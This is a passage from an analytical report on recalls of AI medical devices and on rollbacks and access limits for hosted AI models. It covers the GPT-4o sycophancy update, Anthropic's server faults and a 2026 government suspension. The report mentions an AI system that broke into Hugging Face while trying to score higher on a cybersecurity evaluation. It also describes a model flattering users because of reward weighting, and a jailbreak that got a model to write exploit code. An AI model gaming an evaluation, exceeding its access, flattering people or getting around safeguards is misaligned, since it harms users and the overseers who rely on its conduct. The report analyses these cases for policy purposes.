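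Ren and colleagues tried to separate such influences. They modelled the time from authorisation to recall and estimated a hazard ratio for each characteristic, comparing the risk of recall at any given moment between devices with and without it. They also searched for adverse event reports in the FDA's MAUDE database and for safety notices from manufacturers in 18 European countries.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
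|---|---|---|
| Combines software and hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| European safety notice but no US report | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Reported problem with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No public information on whether there was a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The last three intervals include 1, the ratio that would mean no difference in risk. Ren and colleagues still count these results as signs of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

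Makers had recalled 7.2% of devices with no information about a study and 2.6% of those with a study, a raw ratio of about 2.8. The model reduced this to 1.39. Some of the drop probably comes from adjusting for hardware and other features, and some from the method, which is designed to pull uncertain effects towards 1.

Devices without published studies seem to have more recalls, but there is only weak evidence that the missing studies cause the recalls. A careless company might both skip the study and build a worse product. In that case, requiring a study would help only if it exposed the faults or kept the product off the market.

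Makers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported use problem, or 39%, compared with 3.6% of the others. Ren and colleagues write that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", but they recorded only whether a device had ever had such a report, which might concern a different problem from the recall or come after it. A European safety notice and a US recall are even closer to being the same event, since a maker that corrects a device worldwide may well issue both. Even so, one would expect trouble with use from products that many makers tested on stored images without a doctor present.

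### Whether few recalls mean safe devices

Across these studies, makers had recalled about 5% to 6% of AI devices, a rate that Lin and colleagues describe as lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may be safer, or people may be worse at noticing when they fail.

Adverse event reports offer some evidence that detection is weak. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, covering only 36 of 691 devices. Of the 40 recalled devices, 26 had no reports. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither an American report nor a European notice. Makers must have learned of many faults in other ways, perhaps through their own tests or through complaints they didn't consider reportable. This is good if it means faults get fixed before anyone is hurt, but outsiders can't rely on the public reports for a warning.

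The reports are also heavily concentrated in a few products. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices, and 63% of those reports were for two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit its table, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%.

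The table also lists two reports for software that alerts doctors to urgent scans, a category in which Hardian Health found none. Hardian Health's zeros are therefore not exact, but two reports is still very few for a category with 83 devices.

Even diligent reporters would miss faults that appear only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues describe a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. The fault is obvious only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses, and a form about one patient has no place to record that comparison.

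Recall counts miss some faults and some fixes. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls, and manufacturers don't have to report Class III corrections. A company that fixes ten faults through such updates or corrections can therefore have fewer recalls on record than one that recalls its product twice.

Independent auditors could test whether devices with no reports are safe by choosing 30 of them at random and checking whether each performs as its maker claims on recent patients. If all 30 passed, the zero-event bound would put the share of failing devices below about 10%. If six failed, it would be hard to treat an empty record as evidence of safety. Until someone does this, the recall rate is best read as a minimum for the share of devices with serious faults that their makers have acknowledged.

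### More evidence first, or a clearance that expires

Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective studies before clearance or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker produces confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had no public clinical data, validation after release or proof that the device works in practice.

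The argument for requiring more evidence before a device is sold is that patients shouldn't be the ones to discover that it doesn't work. A maker also has the strongest reason to pay for a study when it can't sell the product without one. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around a tool, withdrawing it is disruptive, so a regulator may hesitate to do so. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that a gap in the evidence can also pass from one 510(k) device to the next.

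But a study of 1,000 patients would probably miss a fault that affects one scan in 10,000, while the fault would soon appear in a widely used product. A trial of diagnostic accuracy probably wouldn't have found the grease or the cracked handle either.

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue that extra oversight should come after release. They warn that heavier review before release would delay useful devices and could still miss problems that take time to appear. They would focus on devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could seriously hurt patients. Makers of devices that keep learning would periodically retest them on the original test data, less often if the results stayed stable. For devices whose outputs vary by design, hospitals would search patient records for errors and share summaries of what they found.

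This would cost less than repeated trials, and sharing results would help hospitals that see too few patients to detect a decline alone. However, the scheme is voluntary, so the makers with the most to hide could stay out. Its focus on variable outputs is also too narrow, because a fixed model can give consistent answers that are wrong for a new group of patients. The kidney model in Toronto failed because the image format had changed, and it would have passed a retest on its original images.

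A clearance that expires would give makers a stronger reason to collect data, but only if they believed the FDA would enforce the expiry. Coleman and Pencina note that the agency has limited power to order surveillance and too few resources to expand it much. When Lee and colleagues checked, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some may have needed only paperwork, but the delays suggest that the FDA might also take years to withdraw a clearance.

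The better choice probably depends on what the software does. If it would replace a doctor's reading, a large prospective study should come before release, because there may be nobody to catch its mistakes. If a doctor still reads every scan, a test at outside hospitals and a modest study of doctors using the software might be enough for a temporary clearance. The maker could then have two years to report on 400 confirmed tumours, including at least 36 in patients under 40, along with the number of scans the software had read. Few makers could find that many tumours in young patients in a prospective study before release.

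The FDA would also need a rule for devices it had cleared by comparison with an earlier device whose clearance then lapsed. If the newer devices could stay on the market, a company could let the clearance for its first version expire and keep selling the second, with the original study still missing.

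## Rollbacks and access limits for hosted AI models

The provider of a hosted model can usually change the service for every user within hours, without telling anyone. This makes harm easier to limit than with cars or medical devices, but outsiders may never learn that anything went wrong.

### Six remedies

Suppose the provider of the chat assistant finds that its new version gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of every 10,000 sessions, up from 1 with the old version. The provider could use one or more of these remedies. The times are approximate.

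| Remedy | How soon it can work | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Hours | The model may ignore the new instruction or apply it to unrelated questions |
| Add a filter that blocks some requests or answers | Hours for a simple rule, days or weeks for a trained classifier | It blocks harmless requests and misses unusual wordings |
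| Restrict a feature or a group of users | Hours, if the provider has built a switch for it | Legitimate users lose the feature, and banned ones open new accounts |
| Roll back | About a day, if the old version is ready to run | Old faults return, and customers' software may depend on the new version |
| Retrain | Weeks or months | Other behaviour may get worse |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everyone loses it, and some people switch to a less safe one |

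At 100 million sessions a day, the new version gives dangerous advice 10,000 more times a day than the old one. If the only remedy were four weeks of retraining, there would be 280,000 extra cases in that time. A system prompt change that prevented half of them would still leave 140,000, while a rollback finished within a day would leave no more than 10,000.

Rolling back is the obvious choice here unless the new version also fixed something. If the old version described methods of self-harm in 3 of every 10,000 sessions and the new one doesn't, a rollback would bring back the worse problem. The provider would probably do better to keep the new version and block medical questions until it has retrained the model.

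### Why nobody can recall released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. They can later publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but they can't change or delete the copies people already have. After OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to GPT-4o, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that with an open model, "you can't roll these things back."

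Suppose 10,000 organisations run their own copies of a faulty model, and 90% install the correction within a month. Some of the other 1,000 have nobody maintaining the software. Others may want to keep the fault, such as fraudsters who use it to write convincing scams. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and filters on the developer's servers don't apply to it.

Open weights have one safety advantage, since the model stays the same until its operator changes it. A hospital can keep using the version it validated, whereas a hosted model may change suddenly. But a developer that publishes weights can't rely on monitoring to limit harm, so it needs stronger evidence before release, especially about severe misuse.

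### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's faulty update flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is much more informative because it covers the tests and the decision to release the update.

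The problem began in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, added fresher data, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

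A small change in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 7.6 to 7.2, if user ratings count for 10% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 7.4 to 7.2, if they count for 20%.

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before users see a model, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process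 measured sycophancy.

The company therefore had to weigh favorable metrics against a vague doubt. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Waymo had needed 13 days to install its school-bus fix on 3,067 cars, while OpenAI's rollback covered a product with 500 million weekly users. But with that many users, even a few days' exposure could affect a very large number of people.

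OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

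Giving testers' doubts more weight is sensible but hard to turn into a rule. If 20 testers each have a 10% chance of finding a harmless update slightly off, at least one of them will do so 88% of the time, so a company that stopped for every such doubt would block most harmless updates. A better response is to test for the suspected problem. OpenAI could have written several hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, then counted how often the old and new versions encouraged it. That would probably have taken days, and nothing in the update was too urgent to wait that long.

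### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A hosted model can also get worse even when its weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | What users got | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, because some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Corrected routing from 4 September |
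| Corrupted output | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | 25–26 August | Answers from which the most probable next word had sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

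A fault that affects few requests can still reach many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a person who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the errors clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A few people therefore had a much worse experience than the average user.

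Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question test. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, the score would drop to about 79.4%, well within the test's margin of error of 2.5 points. In the worst hour, the score would have dropped to about 67%, which is easy to notice, but only a test running on the live servers at that time would have detected it.

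Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the reports were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. Reports about Opus 3 also led it to extend one rollback to that model on 12 September. But the complaints were confusing, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

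The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, so they installed a workaround. In August they replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its live servers. It also added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy.

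These faults mostly affected quality, but a similar one could make a model ignore a safety instruction. Under Pan and colleagues' rule, evidence counts only for the configuration tested. That configuration therefore has to include the servers and the software that chooses each word, as well as the model.

A provider can change a model for everyone at once only if everyone uses the provider's own servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, marks the problem with output quality as resolved on 17 September, but the linked postmortem describes the routing fix as still being rolled out to Amazon's cloud service.

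### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was offered to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was offered to vetted partners who defend computer systems.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government's letter didn't explain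 the security concern in detail and that Anthropic called the action disproportionate.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little or nothing to reduce what attackers could do.

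The government had a reason to act before it knew this. A jailbreak that works for one task may work for others that nobody has tried, and a suspension does less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. That could justify turning the model off for a few days while experts checked. A suspension of nearly three weeks for the public version is harder to justify, as is an order that gave the company so little information about what to fix.

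Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique. Users whose requests it blocks get a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, while CyberScoop gives 99.9%. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one getting through would be 63% at a 99% block rate and about 10% at 99.9%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests would give Anthropic good reason to look at the account. Anthropic also says that any answer that does get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

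The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. People defending their own systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, so many of these blocked requests are probably theirs.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

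### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

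That is a reason to wait, but it is very little evidence, because Amodei's explanation gives no error rates for the classifiers and doesn't define the standard. Outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell or when the pause should end. Johnson reports that outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. They might be able to check the classifiers before Anthropic resumes releases, but the company still makes the decision.

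Some coverage merged this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a training delay of at least six weeks and reports that no specific incident prompted it. The release pause is closer to a failed acceptance criterion than to a recall, because it keeps new models from the public but leaves existing ones in service.

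Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. In the summer, during internal testing at OpenAI, an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Restrictions on customers wouldn't have prevented the breach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

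### Who can compel a remedy

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to follow the rules or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require safety measures if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

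The Commission has less power over models with published weights. It could stop a developer from distributing them further in the EU, but copies already on people's computers would keep working.

In the United States, no regulator has a general power to recall a hosted model as NHTSA can recall a car. The government issued the June order under export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, regardless of whether it is defective. If followed exactly, the order would still have let Americans use a model that the government considered unsafe for foreigners to use.

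The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A 2021 FTC settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Neither case involved a general-purpose model, but an FTC order involving one might impose similar requirements.

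Courts can award damages and order changes to a product. Adam Raine's parents, for example, asked a California court to make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, an early ruling that did not decide whether the app was defective. Lawsuits often take years, while OpenAI replaced its sycophantic update in less than a week. A useful court order would therefore have to cover a behaviour, whichever version of the model produces it.

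### No agreed threshold for a defect

Hosted AI models have no test comparable to those for medical devices and truck wheels. Regulators can compare a medical device with its maker's claims, and American courts have explained what makes a truck wheel defective. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on managing hosted models' risks to the speed of technical change.

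Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale could help companies decide which reports to deal with first, but the proposal doesn't set a score at which a provider must withdraw a model. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't apply to a model that flatters vulnerable people.

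One possible threshold for a recall, similar to the FDA's, is a breach of the provider's own published policy. The GPT-4o update would have met it. Because OpenAI's Model Spec was public, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, could tell Fortune (2025) before the rollback that the model contradicted it. Like medical device makers, though, AI companies could avoid recalls by promising less in their published policies.

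Another criterion is a substantial decline from the previous version. That would have covered Anthropic's server faults, even though they may have injured nobody, but would miss a harm present from the start. An absolute limit, such as one piece of dangerous medical advice per 100,000 sessions, would catch long-standing harms too. Regulators would then have to agree on what counts as dangerous and whose classifier to use.

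### Arguments over a formal recall duty

Amodei wants the government to have such a power over the most capable models. In an essay described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. Two days later, the government in effect reversed the release of two Anthropic models. Anthropic objected to that decision but still wants binding rules with a transparent process that apply equally to all leading developers.

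The best argument for a recall duty is that a silent fix helps only future users. Someone whom the sycophantic model encouraged to stop taking medication may still be following that advice after the rollback. OpenAI explained the failure publicly, but another company might roll back its model without explaining why. With a recall notice, affected users would learn what had happened, and researchers would have a record of the cause, the dates and the remedy. Companies also lose money by restricting a popular product, so they have a reason to wait too long.

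Opponents can reply that providers already fix many faults before a regulator could review a report. Providers also change their systems constantly, so a low threshold for recalls could produce thousands of trivial ones. The threat of a recall might discourage companies from looking for problems, and a detailed public notice about a jailbreak could teach others to use it. After the June order, it is also plausible that an official might misuse the power or act on weak evidence.

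The objection about speed is the weakest, because a provider can apply a remedy first and file the report afterwards, as Waymo did with its school-bus hotfix. Security researchers already address the disclosure problem by not publishing the details of a software flaw until there is a fix. The lack of a threshold is a more serious objection, because neither a company nor a court could tell when a broadly worded duty applied.

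A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty. A provider would have to report within a few days whenever it rolled back, restricted or withdrew a model for safety reasons, and explain how it would check that the remedy worked. A regulator could compel a remedy only for severe harms, and would have to give written reasons that the provider could quickly challenge in court. This duty would still miss faults that a provider chose to ignore, so it would need to be combined with incident reports and outside audits.

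The duty should also cover people who have already been harmed. If a model gave 40,000 people dangerous medical advice before a rollback, its provider could use a classifier to search the conversations it still had and send a correction to the users who received the advice. Some would have deleted their conversations, and the classifier would miss others. But a correction that reached even half of the 40,000 could prevent injuries that the rollback came too late to stop.
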